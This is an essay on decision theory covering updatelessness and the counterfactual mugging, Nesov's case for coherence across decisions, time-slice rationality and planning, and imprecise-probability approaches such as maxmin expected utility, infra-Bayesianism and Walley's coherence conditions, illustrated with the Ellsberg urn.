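*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* illustrates this with Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having a policy of updating. Suppose your prior gave you an even chance of being born there or on Earth, and the lizards pay $20,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega on Earth. Omega's offer is worth $4,950 to someone on Earth, so by your prior, paying is worth 1/2 × $4,950 = $2,475 and refusing is worth 1/2 × $20,000 = $10,000. You therefore refuse Omega, even if you have lived on Earth all your life and have seen no sign of Lizard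 World.

The case of No-mega, who rewards people for refusing to pay Omega, raised the same problem for a single choice. Lizard World matters more because agents need broad priors. An agent that doesn't know what kind of world it will live in has to take many strange possibilities seriously to learn which one is true. But an updateless agent keeps making choices for the sake of the strange possibilities after learning that they are false.

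One commenter objected that updating agents have a similar problem, since they might avoid apples all their lives because they believe in a god who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating them. The author replied that an updating agent can at least lower its probability for such a god if the evidence counts against it, while for an updateless agent only the prior probability matters. Another commenter pointed out that there might be as many worlds that punish a policy as worlds that reward it. The author agreed that the essay had overstated how often the problem would arise, but doubted that the rewards and punishments would all cancel out.

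The same difficulty affects agents that have to learn what is valuable. Suppose an AI system considers it equally likely that only puppies matter and that only rainbows matter, and will find out which is true. It can fill its universe with puppies, worth 90 if puppies matter, or with rainbows, worth 100 if rainbows matter.

| Policy | If each hypothesis values only its own universe | If each hypothesis values both universes |
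|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |

In the middle column, the updateless agent does what we would want. In the right-hand column, under the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows made in the universe where puppies turn out to matter also count, and under the puppy hypothesis, so do puppies made in the universe where rainbows matter. Rainbows are easier to make, so the agent makes them everywhere, including where it has learned that they are worthless. The author calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". They can make sense, though a commenter wasn't sure of this, because a goal can concern things that are the same in every world, such as facts of mathematics, which include what happens in simulations of other universes.

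One could conclude that consistency shouldn't be pursued this far. Consistent beliefs have little value if they are wrong. An agent that updates from a reasonable prior can usually recover from a bad start as evidence comes in. An updateless agent can change its mind about the facts but not about the prior by which it judges policies, so errors in that prior may be permanent. Dating the prior further back makes the agent more consistent over its lifetime, but it also means the agent knew less when it settled how to behave.

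### Nesov's positive case

Nesov's argument for coherence first considers an updateless agent's actions one at a time. An agent that supposedly wants money gives a stranger $100 a week and gets nothing back. Each payment conflicts with that supposed goal, and makes sense only as part of a policy that also covers the case where the coin lands heads. Nesov thinks expected utility can't explain what is missing when the actions are considered separately, because expected utility is itself a product of assuming that decisions cohere.

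He then suggests that it is a natural principle in its own right that an agent's actions should agree to some extent with a stable preference, whether or not that preference takes the form of expected utility. If so, the principle counts against pure updatelessness, even though an updateless agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior.

Nesov also asks what makes several decisions the decisions of one agent. In an updateless agent, a single decision determines every action. An agent that updates has no such common source, because the version that saw heads and the version that saw tails each work out what is best for themselves. Yet we think of these versions as one agent with one set of aims. Nesov infers that they share some other kind of identity, which would be the origin of their common preference but wouldn't control all their actions through one decision.

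The updateless reply is that a good policy already provides all the coordination anyone could want. The payments seem to conflict with the agent's aims only if we judge them by what happens after tails, as an updating agent would. Each payment serves its purpose within the policy as a whole. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* gives this view to an imaginary critic, who says that an updateless agent passes up the best local act only when it has a good reason. The paper answers that a reason that comes from the prior is only as good as the prior.

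The critic replies that an agent has to trust its own prior, because it considers no other probabilities more accurate. But we often trust probabilities that we don't yet know. Alice can think that Bob is better informed than she is, or that she will be better informed herself next year. The critic says a good policy allows for this by specifying what Alice should do after each thing Bob might say. She would have to consider all his possible opinions in advance, and she can't do so if his beliefs are as complicated as her own. The same is true of her future beliefs.

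This seems to be the best argument on Nesov's side. An agent that could survey everything it might ever come to believe could make one decision and never need another, and Nesov's point that a single decision has nothing to be coherent with would hardly matter. Any agent with limited powers of thought has to leave some decisions for later, and we can ask whether those fit with its earlier ones. Nesov himself relies more on the intuition that coherence is a natural requirement, which a committed updateless theorist may not share.

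### A coalition that members can leave

Nesov has also suggested how such an agent might be organised, in a discussion of corrigible AI systems, by which he means systems that look to the world to find out what their goal is. Versions of such a system that have seen different things will have different goals as well as different beliefs. To act on one updateless decision, they must base it on the rough goal that a less informed version could work out.

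He proposes thinking of these versions of the agent as a coalition. A less informed version works out a bargain among the better informed ones, and they carry out the bargain as long as they listen to the less informed version. A version can leave the coalition by no longer listening, which limits how updateless the agent is.

In the repeated mugging, the version that saw tails might pay for a while and then leave the coalition. But Nesov gave only a sketch, and didn't specify when a version may leave or how the versions bargain. If the tails version may leave as soon as it would gain by leaving, it leaves in the first week, Omega predicts this, and the version that saw heads gets nothing. If it may never leave, the coalition is just an updateless agent. Until someone supplies a rule between these extremes, we can't use the proposal to decide what to do when Omega asks for payment.

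A commenter on the essay added a reason to expect some limits. Versions of an agent that have less in common find it harder to coordinate, so an agent might make many local commitments among versions that are more alike. The commenter thought these commitments should remain open to further coordination, and that a commitment that rules this out is bad.

The essay tries to apply bargaining directly to the mugging. Suppose Omega will visit five times, you have $500, and the heads and tails branches bargain by maximising the product of their final wealth, much as Alice and Bob did with their expected utilities.

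| Times you pay | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best policy is to pay twice, which fits the feeling that it is reasonable to pay Omega for a while but not forever. By the complete class theorem, paying twice must maximise some weighted sum of the two results. It does so only if tails has a weight of 100/101, and at that weight every number of payments is equally good. The bargain therefore weights the results as if the fair coin were about 99% likely to land tails.

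It also depends on counting wealth from zero. If we count from the $500 that the agent has in each branch when there is no deal, any payment makes the agent in the tails branch worse off, so it won't agree to even one. The author admits that the agent in the tails branch has nothing to gain, and imagines the payments as part of some larger bargain in which it gets something back. Nobody has worked out what that bargain would be.

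### Choosing what to update on

An agent can update on some kinds of information and not others in many ways. For example, it can use information only after a delay. The essay calls a condition of this kind Eventual Learning. At each time t, the agent chooses the policy that is best by the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to some earlier time s. As t grows, s must also grow without limit.

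For example, an agent might always use its beliefs from a year ago. In the repeated mugging, it pays for 52 weeks, losing $5,200, and then stops because its year-old beliefs now include the result of the toss. If Omega instead tosses a new coin each week, the year-old beliefs never include the latest result, so once the agent has learned how Omega behaves, it keeps paying. This seems close to what many people would want.

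The drawback is that the agent's plans change over time. At the start it would rather pay forever than for only a year, so it has a reason to bind itself. The author doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and replies that updateless agents might want to change themselves too. The earlier argument that they are reflectively stable assumes that only the agent's policy affects the outcome and that the agent can tell which policy is best. The author knows of no general proof that an updateless agent would leave its own decision theory alone. An agent with a broad prior might notice that the prior will stop it from learning, and rewrite itself.

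A commenter thought the general claim was probably false, because an agent's later decisions may be linked to different things from its earlier ones. For example, the choices of a person who programs an AI may resemble those of other people, while the AI's choices a thousand years later may resemble those of other AIs. The programmer might then not want the AI to decide for itself. The author replied that assuming both decisions are linked to the same things would rule this out. The commenter agreed, but thought this was a lot to assume.

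Another option is to update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent pays Omega on the coin, however many weeks Omega asks, but stops paying on the digit of pi once it knows the answer. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it has a principled way to treat the two muggings differently. But judged by its earlier uncertainty, it does worse whenever someone bets on its ignorance of mathematics. It also still has the problem of Lizard World, because learning that you live on Earth is an observation.

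*Open-minded updatelessness* concerns possibilities that the agent hasn't thought of. Someone who has never imagined No-mega hasn't assigned it any probability, not even a low one. When an open-minded updateless agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior to include that possibility and re-evaluates its plan using the revised prior. It can do this without updating on the coin, because discovering that a possibility exists is different from observing that it is actual. But it will keep paying in the repeated mugging unless it thinks of something new that counts against paying.

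An agent can't avoid choosing among these options by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. Its decision about what to use would then depend on everything it had learned, and a predictor could exploit that. If the decision didn't depend on what it had learned, the agent would be updateless after all. So it has to choose in advance what to let its actions depend on, when it knows least about the consequences.

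The danger of choosing too early is clearest when two such agents meet. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other. A driver who goes straight gains 1 if the other swerves, and both lose 10 if neither swerves. Each is 95% sure that the other will swerve for anyone who has committed to going straight. Committing therefore has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, compared with 0 for swerving. Both commit before learning anything about the other, and both lose 10. A driver who looked first could have swerved, but if the other driver knew this, it would have good reason to go straight. Neither policy is safe against every kind of driver, and how much to update depends on beliefs that may be wrong.

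### Coherence as a limit on losses

We could also require coherence only in the long run. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a standard of this kind for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. We can treat such an agent's probability for a statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The agent revises its prices every day as it proves more theorems. Its prices meet the standard if no trader with a reasonably fast computer program can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

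The prices may be inconsistent on any given day, but the agent can't go on making a mistake that such a trader could exploit forever. If it kept selling 50-cent tickets on a digit it had proved to be 1, a trader could buy one every day. So in this theory the agent must learn from its calculations to be coherent.

Demski takes up the idea in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), arguing that an agent needs only expectations about how good various events would be, not a function that assigns a utility to every complete description of the world. These expectations have to fit together well enough that traders with limited computing power can't exploit them. A participant in the 2022 thread recommended the essay to people puzzled by Garrabrant's claim, but thought it made a somewhat different point. That seems right, because Demski's agent still averages over possibilities, which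 Garrabrant thinks an agent may give up.

Anyone who paid Omega forever would fail the same standard if we applied it to payments, since their losses have no limit in any world their evidence leaves open, but someone who paid for only a year would meet it. An updateless theorist would object that the standard leaves out the heads world just because the evidence has ruled it out. So the standard shows what coherence could mean for an agent that learns, but it can't settle whether one ought to be that kind of agent.

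### Time-slices and plans

On all these proposals, an agent's decisions at different times should fit together somehow. Brian Hedden denies this in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He thinks that, as far as rationality is concerned, you are related to your past and future selves in much the same way as to other people. His reasons come partly from puzzle cases in which it is unclear whether a later person is the same as an earlier one. He thinks that what you ought to believe or do shouldn't depend on the answer.

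In *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman reviews Hedden's book on the subject and picks out two central claims. The first is that every requirement of rationality concerns how you are at a single time. The second is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should affect what you think now only in the way your beliefs about other people's attitudes do.

If Hedden is right, Nesov is looking for something that doesn't exist. Having paid Omega for 99 weeks gives you no reason to pay in the hundredth, and stopping is no more incoherent than it would be if 99 other people had paid before you. But Hedden's view doesn't favour the usual account of updating either, because he rejects the rule that your present degrees of belief must fit your old ones. He says you should go by your present situation.

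Hedden's view also leaves room for updatelessness. Suppose that each week you ask which policy would be best for someone with no evidence at all, and then follow it. You would pay every week because you were applying the same standard each time, as a stranger in your position could, and not out of loyalty to an earlier decision. The evidence-free prior that Meacham prefers allows for this. Hedden's view therefore counts against a requirement to stick to one's own past decisions, but it doesn't settle whether the standard we apply now should include the heads world.

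The obvious objection is that much of what we do takes time. A reviewer of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of getting a degree, which requires you to choose a subject and then keep studying it. The philosopher Michael Bratman makes plans of this kind central to his account of agency. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) says that almost everything we do intentionally belongs to some larger activity that we have partly planned. A plan settles some questions, raises others about how to carry it out, and rules out answers that don't fit with it. If you have decided to study chemistry, you no longer have to ask whether to study history, but you have to choose a laboratory course, and you can't choose one that clashes with your other classes.

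Bratman thinks plans should be consistent, include the means to their ends, and have some stability over time. He grants that following these norms is useful, but doesn't think their usefulness fully explains why we should follow them in a particular case. He adds that following them is a condition of governing oneself, both at a given time and over time. Some critics accept this explanation for a single time but doubt that governing oneself over time can support norms in the same way.

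Hedden can say that your present intention to get a degree, together with your present beliefs, is enough to explain what you should do today. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) replies that we need at least one norm that extends over time, a norm requiring us to fill in the details of our partial plans. Someone who intends to get a degree but never chooses a subject needn't be irrational at any one moment, but has still gone wrong over the years. The article also considers whether Hedden could explain this on his own view. *A Reply to the Synchronist* defends a different kind of norm, which applies to mental processes such as reasoning. Hedden has allowed that there may be requirements on reasoning, provided they derive from requirements on what one believes and intends at each moment.

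Bratman's account comes closer than Hedden's to what Nesov wants, because it describes one way separate decisions can belong to one agent without all following from a single choice. Unlike an updateless policy, which is complete from the beginning, a partial plan leaves many decisions for later, and each of these has to fit with the ones already made.

It doesn't follow that a planner should pay Omega forever. In Nesov's original mugging you had no plan, because you had never heard of the game. In the repeated version you could make a plan after the first week, and Bratman would count having one as some reason not to reconsider every time Omega asked for money. But he defends only a modest preference for sticking to plans, so someone who had paid for years and saw no further point in it would be free to stop.

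## The Ellsberg urn: coherence rules without expected utility

Nesov didn't say what kind of coherence an agent needs, if not the kind that leads to expected utility. Statisticians and economists have precisely defined one alternative. In their models, agents don't know the odds they face, so they use a set of priors instead of a single one and satisfy a weaker version of the independence axiom.

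The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 imagined an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow, but you don't know how many of each. You can bet on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn.

| Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

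People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer black or yellow to red or yellow. Each time they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know. No single prior fits both choices. If q is the probability of black, the first choice requires q to be below 1/3. Adding yellow to both bets raises their chances of winning equally, so the second choice requires q to be above 1/3. The two bets in each pair pay the same if yellow is drawn, so these preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

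### Judging a bet by its worst prior

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule that produces these choices, now called maxmin expected utility. The agent has a set C of priors, works out a bet's expected utility under each, and values the bet at the lowest result:

V(f) = the minimum, over all p in C, of the sum of p(s) × u(f(s)) over the possible states s.

For the urn, C contains a prior for every number of black balls from 0 to 60, and all mixtures of these priors. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, a bet on red is worth 1/3, a bet on black 0, a bet on black or yellow 2/3, and a bet on red or yellow 1/3.

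The agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Instead of full independence, they satisfy what Gilboa and Schmeidler call certainty-independence, which means that mixing two bets with the same constant prize, in the same proportion, never changes which one the agent prefers. The constant adds the same amount to a bet's expected utility under every prior, so the prior that was worst for the bet is still the worst.

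Mixing one bet with another can change which prior is worst. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you hold a bet on red or a bet on yellow. In the worst case the urn contains no yellow balls, and this mixture is worth 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The same mixture of black and yellow is worth 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 whatever the urn contains. The agent preferred red to black, but when each is mixed with yellow, it prefers the mixture with black. It also prefers that mixture to black or yellow alone. Each is worth 0 separately, but in the mixture, fewer balls of one color are offset by more of the other. Gilboa and Schmeidler call a preference for such mixtures uncertainty aversion and take it as an axiom.

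Maxmin departs from expected utility in a different way than Garrabrant's proposal does. The married couple in his example violated independence even though they knew all the chances. A maxmin agent that knows all the chances has only one expected utility to consider for each lottery, so it satisfies independence in full.

The rule can be extremely cautious. If an agent that cares only about expected dollars must choose between $1,000 if the ball is black and $1 if it is red, it will bet on red, because the urn might contain no black balls. Much of this caution comes from the set of priors. If the agent were sure that the urn held at least five black balls, it would value the $1,000 bet at about $56. But the theory has no criterion for when an agent may exclude the extreme cases.

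### Hearing that the ball isn't yellow

Now suppose the agent holds a bet that pays on yellow. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent chooses red or black as a second winning colour.

In advance, the agent prefers to plan on black. That plan wins if the ball is black or yellow, so it is worth 2/3, while planning on red is worth only 1/3. The agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If the urn contains k black balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + k) and the chance of black is k/(30 + k). An agent that updates every prior in its set finds that red has a chance of at least 1/3, while black might have none, so it abandons its plan and chooses red.

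Yudkowsky's switch costs this agent a penny each way, as it did Allais's chooser. The agent pays to move the switch from red to black before the draw, and pays to move it back if told that the ball isn't yellow. An agent that foresees this change of mind will instead pay not to be told whether the ball is yellow. It then has to name a colour in advance, and naming black gives it a bet worth 2/3. If it is told, it expects to switch back to red and end up with a bet worth 1/3.

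### Keeping the yellow branch in the sum

The reversal happens because updating discards what the agent would have won on yellow. With a single prior, this doesn't change how the agent ranks the two options, since the yellow branch adds the same amount to both. With a set of priors, the yellow branch adds more under some priors than under others, and so affects which prior is worst.

| Black balls in the urn | Value of the yellow branch | Choosing red, yellow branch included | Choosing black, yellow branch included |
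|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60/90 | 90/90 | 60/90 |
| 30 | 30/90 | 60/90 | 60/90 |
| 60 | 0 | 30/90 | 60/90 |

If the agent keeps the yellow branch in the sum, betting on black has a lowest value of 60/90 and betting on red 30/90, as planned. An urn with few black balls is bad for a bet on black, but it has many yellow balls, so the agent would probably have won already.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (Diffractor) generalized this repair into a theory called infra-Bayesianism, which they presented in the 2020 LessWrong post *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. After an observation, their agent keeps a measure and a constant for each of its priors. The measure gives the remaining possibilities their original weights, without scaling them up to add to 1. The constant is the expected value the agent would have received from the possibilities it has ruled out. For the urn with 20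 black balls, the measure is 30/90 on red and 20/90 on black, and the constant is 40/90. To evaluate an option, the agent adds the constant to the option's value under the measure for each prior, then takes the minimum of these sums.

One can then rescale the results. Let E be the observed event and g the payoffs the agent would have had outside it. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Write V(x, g) for the agent's original valuation of getting x within E and g elsewhere. The updated value of a bet f is

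(V(f, g) − V(0, g)) / (V(1, g) − V(0, g)).

With a single prior, g cancels and the formula gives ordinary conditional expectation. In the staged bet, yellow wins, so g is 1 and the formula gives 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red. If yellow paid nothing, g would be 0 and the formula would give 0 for black and 1 for red. The agent would then choose red, as it would have planned.

An earlier rule came close to this. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler defined updates that compare options by filling in a fixed payoff outside the observed event. As Pires explains, they favoured filling in the best possible prize, as though the agent were disappointed that the event had happened. This keeps only the priors that made the event most likely. "Not yellow" is most likely if the urn has no yellow balls, so the rule gives black a probability of 2/3 and red 1/3. That is right when yellow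 wins, but the rule gives the same probabilities when yellow pays nothing, and then it reverses a plan to choose red. To protect every plan, the agent has to fill in the payoff it would actually have received if the event had not happened.

### What the agent would have done otherwise

What an agent would have received if events had gone differently can depend on its own choices, as another of Kosoy and Appel's examples shows. You see a fair coin land and say "heads" or "tails". You don't know which of two sets of rules applies and can't put a probability on either. Under the first, you get 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under the second, you get 0.5 after tails whatever you say, but after heads you get 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

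Suppose the coin has landed heads. If you consider only this branch, each answer gives 1 under one set of rules and 0 under the other, so they look equally good. Including the tails branch breaks the tie, in a direction that depends on what you would have said there:

| What you would have said after tails | Worst-case value of saying "heads" now | Worst-case value of saying "tails" now |
|---|---|---|
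| "Tails" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 0.25 | 0 |

The best complete policy is to say "tails" however the coin lands, which guarantees 0.5. But an agent that would mistakenly have said "heads" after tails should also say "heads" after heads. Its answer after heads therefore depends on a mistake it would have made after tails, even though the coin has already landed heads.

Anyone who accepts separability will find this absurd. The agent also faces the complexity of resolute choice, because the constant has to cover every branch it has ever ruled out. If the agent revises the unreached choice for each option, as Wakker proposed, it compares the best figure in each column, 0.25 and 0.5, and says "tails". Its answer then no longer depends on one particular plan, but it still needs to know what it could have done after tails.

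The infra-Bayesian agent can also pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging, although it has an update rule. In Kosoy and Appel's construction, the set contains one environment in which Omega has predicted payment and another in which it has predicted refusal. An agent that proves a prediction wrong gets an enormous reward, called Nirvana. If the agent would pay, it expects $4,950 in the first environment. This is its worst case, because in the second environment the coin lands tails half the time, and the agent then pays, contradicts the prediction and reaches Nirvana. If the agent would refuse, its worst case is the second environment, where it gets nothing. The agent therefore pays, because paying has the better worst case.

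The construction works less well when a wrong prediction prevents the agent from disproving it. In the transparent-box problem, a predictor that expects you to take both boxes leaves one empty, so you never get to show what you would have done if it were full. Brittany Gelb's newer exposition, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, covers the mugging and several versions of the box problem for an agent that faces them repeatedly. It also states a condition, pseudocausality, under which this kind of translation preserves the best policy.

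### Walley's conditions

The minimum over a set of priors may look like an arbitrary way to combine them. The statistician Peter Walley showed in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) that it follows from conditions on betting prices. Let L(f) be the highest price an agent will pay for a bet f, with prices and payoffs measured in utility. If the agent has a price for every bet with bounded payoffs, its prices are coherent when three conditions hold:

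1. L(f) is at least the lowest amount f can pay.
2. Multiplying every payoff of f by a positive number multiplies L(f) by that number.
3. L(f + g) is at least L(f) + L(g).

Walley calls L(f) the lower prevision of f, which here means its lower expectation. He proves that the three conditions hold exactly when there is a set of priors such that L(f) is the minimum expected value of f for every f. With a single prior, the inequality in the third condition becomes an equation, L(f + g) = L(f) + L(g), and this is the only difference between these agents and expected-value maximisers.

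We can easily check that minima satisfy the conditions. The third holds because, under the prior that is worst for f + g, each of f and g is worth at least its own minimum. For the converse, with finitely many states, we can separate bets as we separated policies in the complete class theorem. If a bet is worth less than 0 to the agent, a flat surface through the origin separates it from all the bets worth at least 0. The slope of that surface gives a prior under which the excluded bet has a negative expected value, and the set of all such priors reproduces the agent's prices.

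The third condition rules out combinations of prices that look harmless one at a time. Suppose an agent values a bet by averaging its best and worst expected values, with a weight of 3/4 on the best. It will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the ball is black, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it is yellow. If it buys both, it spends a dollar and gets back a dollar if the ball isn't red and nothing if it is, so it can lose but can't gain. A coherent agent that pays 50 cents for each ticket must be willing to pay at least a dollar for the pair, which it could justify only by thinking the urn contains no red balls.

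The complete class theorem gives weights for almost any single choice, but the weights can differ from one choice to the next. Walley's conditions require the same set of priors for every bet, though they still allow more than expected utility does. For example, no single probability fits the trader who would neither buy nor sell at 40 cents or at 60 cents, but under Walley's conditions it is coherent to buy only at 30 cents or less and sell only at 70 cents or more.

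The conditions measure payoffs in utility, so, like the complete class theorem, they assume expected utility wherever the odds are known. The third condition also assumes that an agent should accept two bets together if each is acceptable separately.

Walley's theory also allows an agent to reverse its staged plan. Walley connects prices at different times through bets that are called off, with the stake returned, if some event fails to happen. The price an agent will pay for a bet on red after hearing "not yellow" should match the price it would pay in advance for a bet on red that is called off if the ball is yellow. For this urn, the method gives prices of 1/3 for red and 0 for black after the announcement, as updating every prior does. An agent can therefore satisfy Walley's conditions before and after the announcement, rank its options by their lower values each time, and still reverse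 its plan.

But Walley doesn't require an agent to rank options by their lower values. He counts one option as better than another if the agent would pay something to exchange the second for the first. Exchanging a bet on red for a bet on black gains 1 if the ball is black and loses 1 if it is red. Before the announcement, this exchange has a worst expected value of −1/3, when there are no black balls. The opposite exchange also has a worst expected value of −1/3, when there are sixty, so neither bet is better than the other. This is also true after the announcement, so the agent never pays to move the switch in either direction.

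An agent can avoid the pump by giving up completeness. Maxmin agents are vulnerable because they rank all options by their lowest expected utility and also update every prior. An agent without a complete ranking may plan to choose black, but it may also plan to choose red. Its way of comparing bets therefore permits the Ellsberg choices but doesn't require them.

### Sets of priors that fit the tree

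Another response keeps the complete maxmin ranking and updates every prior, but restricts which sets of priors the agent can have. In *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, Sarin and Wakker (1998) consider a firm that learns whether its production costs are high or low, then decides how to market its product without knowing the size of the market. They give each chance event its own set of probabilities. The agent's overall set contains every prior formed by taking one probability from each event's set and multiplying along the branches. Sarin and Wakker prove that an agent with such a set can work backwards from the end of the tree, ignoring what can no longer happen, and reach the same valuations as it would by comparing complete plans with the maxmin rule. Later writers call these sets rectangular.

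This is reasonable if the firm learns nothing about the market from its production costs. But in Ellsberg's urn the two stages are connected. The chance of yellow can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red once yellow is excluded can be anything from 1/3 to 1. If we allow every combination, the set includes a prior in which yellow has no chance and red is certain. That prior describes an urn with 90 red balls, though the agent knows there are 30. Under it, a bet on black or yellow can't win, so a bet with a known 2/3 chance of winning is now worth 0. The agent plans to bet on red and then does so, but it is consistent only because it has discarded the information that only 30 balls are red.

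Sarin and Wakker require consistency only within the tree the agent faces. The agent could therefore use one set when a single draw settles everything and another when an announcement comes first. It would then keep Ellsberg's preferences in the first case, but it would value the same bet differently depending on the order in which it learned things, as did the choosers who gave up reduction in the Allais case. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, reach a similar trade-off. Their agents also work backwards and ignore what can no longer happen, but may care about when uncertainty is resolved.

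The restriction is tighter for some other theories. Rank-dependent utility, for example, distorts probabilities according to how good the outcomes are. Sarin and Wakker find that it can meet their conditions only if it departs from expected utility in at most one stage of a tree.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict rests on a mistake about which plans people make. In his version, an investor is considering a company that is testing its only drug. She knows that the drug has a 1/3 chance of performing normally, but not how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad performance. The usual argument assumes she is planning for exactly two possible reports, that performance is bad or that it isn't. But she might also think the company could publish full results or say nothing. If she thinks silence is possible, her choice today covers both learning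 that performance isn't bad and learning nothing. She may want different bets in those two cases, so her preference today needn't match the one she would have after learning that performance isn't bad.

Hill then shows that if she expects exactly those two reports, and her preferences are dynamically consistent in his sense, her set of priors must be essentially rectangular. In that case she doesn't have Ellsberg's preferences, so the argument doesn't apply to her. If she has those preferences, she must be planning for some other set of reports. Hill uses the same idea to explain why people with such preferences turn down free information. In his account, they do so only when accepting it would mean losing other information they had expected.

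This is a good reply to anyone who uses Ellsberg's original choices to argue that people are inconsistent, because the original problem includes no promised announcement. It is less satisfying for the staged urn, where the agent knows in advance that it will be told whether the ball is yellow. According to Hill, a consistent agent in that position can't have the preferences that led it to plan on black. But the promised announcement doesn't change how many balls of each colour there are, and it is hard to see why it should make a known 2/3 chance worth less.

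### When the plan looks wrong

So far the plan has seemed better than the later choice, because a bet on black or yellow has a known 2/3 chance of winning. In other worst-case problems, most people would prefer the later choice. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) study rules that a researcher chooses before seeing any data to minimise the largest possible regret. A rule's regret is how much worse it does on average than one could do by knowing the truth.

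In one of Lim and Park's examples, 1,000 patients receive an old treatment and 550 recover, while 100 receive a new treatment and 99 recover. The rule subtracts one half from each group's recovery rate, multiplies the result by the group's size, and picks the treatment with the higher score. The old treatment scores 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 and the new one 100 × 0.49 = 49, so the rule picks the treatment with a 55% recovery rate over the one with 99%. Lim and Park show that a prior can justify the rule only if it assigns probability 1 to the two true rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points, regardless of the data, even though the observed rates here differ by 44 points.

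A defender of the plan can reply that, in the design being analysed, a fair coin assigns each patient to a treatment. A split of 1,000 to 100 would therefore practically never happen, and a rule can give terrible advice there without losing much on average. But in their simulations, Lim and Park also find less extreme conflicts with ordinary significance tests, and these are not rare enough to ignore, especially when recovery rates are close to 0 or 1.

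Their remedy starts from the later choice. The researcher assigns probabilities to the possible data, decides which set of beliefs to use after each result, and evaluates a rule by averaging the worst cases:

the sum, over all possible data z, of μ(z) × the lowest expected value of the rule's action under the beliefs for z.

Here μ(z) is the probability of seeing z. The best rule then prescribes whatever the researcher will want to do after seeing the data. In the urn, with a 1/3 chance of yellow and beliefs formed by updating every prior, planning on red scores 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 and planning on black scores 1/3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. So the agent plans on red and sticks to it. As with rectangular sets, the criterion achieves consistency by leaving out the connection between yellow and black.

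The infra-Bayesian repair keeps the value of all the data that might have arrived, so it would instead make the researcher follow the original rule and give the next patient the old treatment. This consistency is therefore attractive only to the extent that the original worst-case plan is.

### Where the priors come from

The axioms imply that an agent with certain preferences has a set of priors, but they don't determine which set to start with. We can list the possible contents of the urn, but we can rarely list the possibilities in real problems.

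Kosoy and Appel offer one reason why a set might be better than one prior. An agent that is part of the world can't describe the whole world exactly, so every exact hypothesis it considers may be false. A set can record a partial regularity, such as "every second digit is 0", and leave everything else open. The agent can then aim for results that are guaranteed whenever the regularity holds, but it still needs to decide which regularities to consider.

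In practice, people often build the set of priors from data and rebuild it when more data arrive. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) shows that rebuilding the set can overturn an agent's plan even if the agent agrees that it should update every prior. Suppose demand for a product is high or low, and the agent puts the chance of high demand between 30% and 70%. It then sees a signal that has an 80% chance of appearing if demand is high and a 20% chance if demand is low. Updating every prior would move the range to about 63% to 90%, but the agent recalculates the range from scratch and gets 70% to 90%.

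The agent must choose between a safe option that pays 0.3 and a risky option that pays 1 if demand is high and −1 if it is low. Under the updated range, the risky option has a worst-case value of about 0.26, so the agent had planned to choose the safe option. Under the rebuilt range, that value is 0.4, so the agent chooses the risky option.

One reason to rebuild the set is that, in this example, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds at both ends of the range by four, so the upper odds remain the same multiple of the lower odds however often the agent updates. Yanç proves that, under certain conditions on the evidence, a method of rebuilding can't both agree exactly with earlier plans and shrink the whole set towards an intermediate value, unless it used a single prior all along. An agent that wants its range to narrow in this way must accept that it will sometimes judge its decisions by a different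 standard from the one it planned with. Updateless agents face a similar choice between learning and keeping a fixed prior.

### One ranking or many decisions

Nesov wanted a principle that connects separate decisions. Walley's conditions provide one that is exact but weaker than expected utility. They require an agent's prices for many bets to fit one set of priors, and Walley uses called-off bets to connect the agent's prices before an observation to its prices afterward.

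But they apply only to an agent that prices many bets. An updateless agent that faces the staged urn once picks the plan to choose black. That plan fits both the full set of priors and a single prior under which the urn probably holds more than thirty black balls. The choice doesn't show which the agent has, or require it to price any other bet. Nesov's complaint about updateless theories therefore applies here too, unless we give the agent a reason to care about bets it will never be offered.

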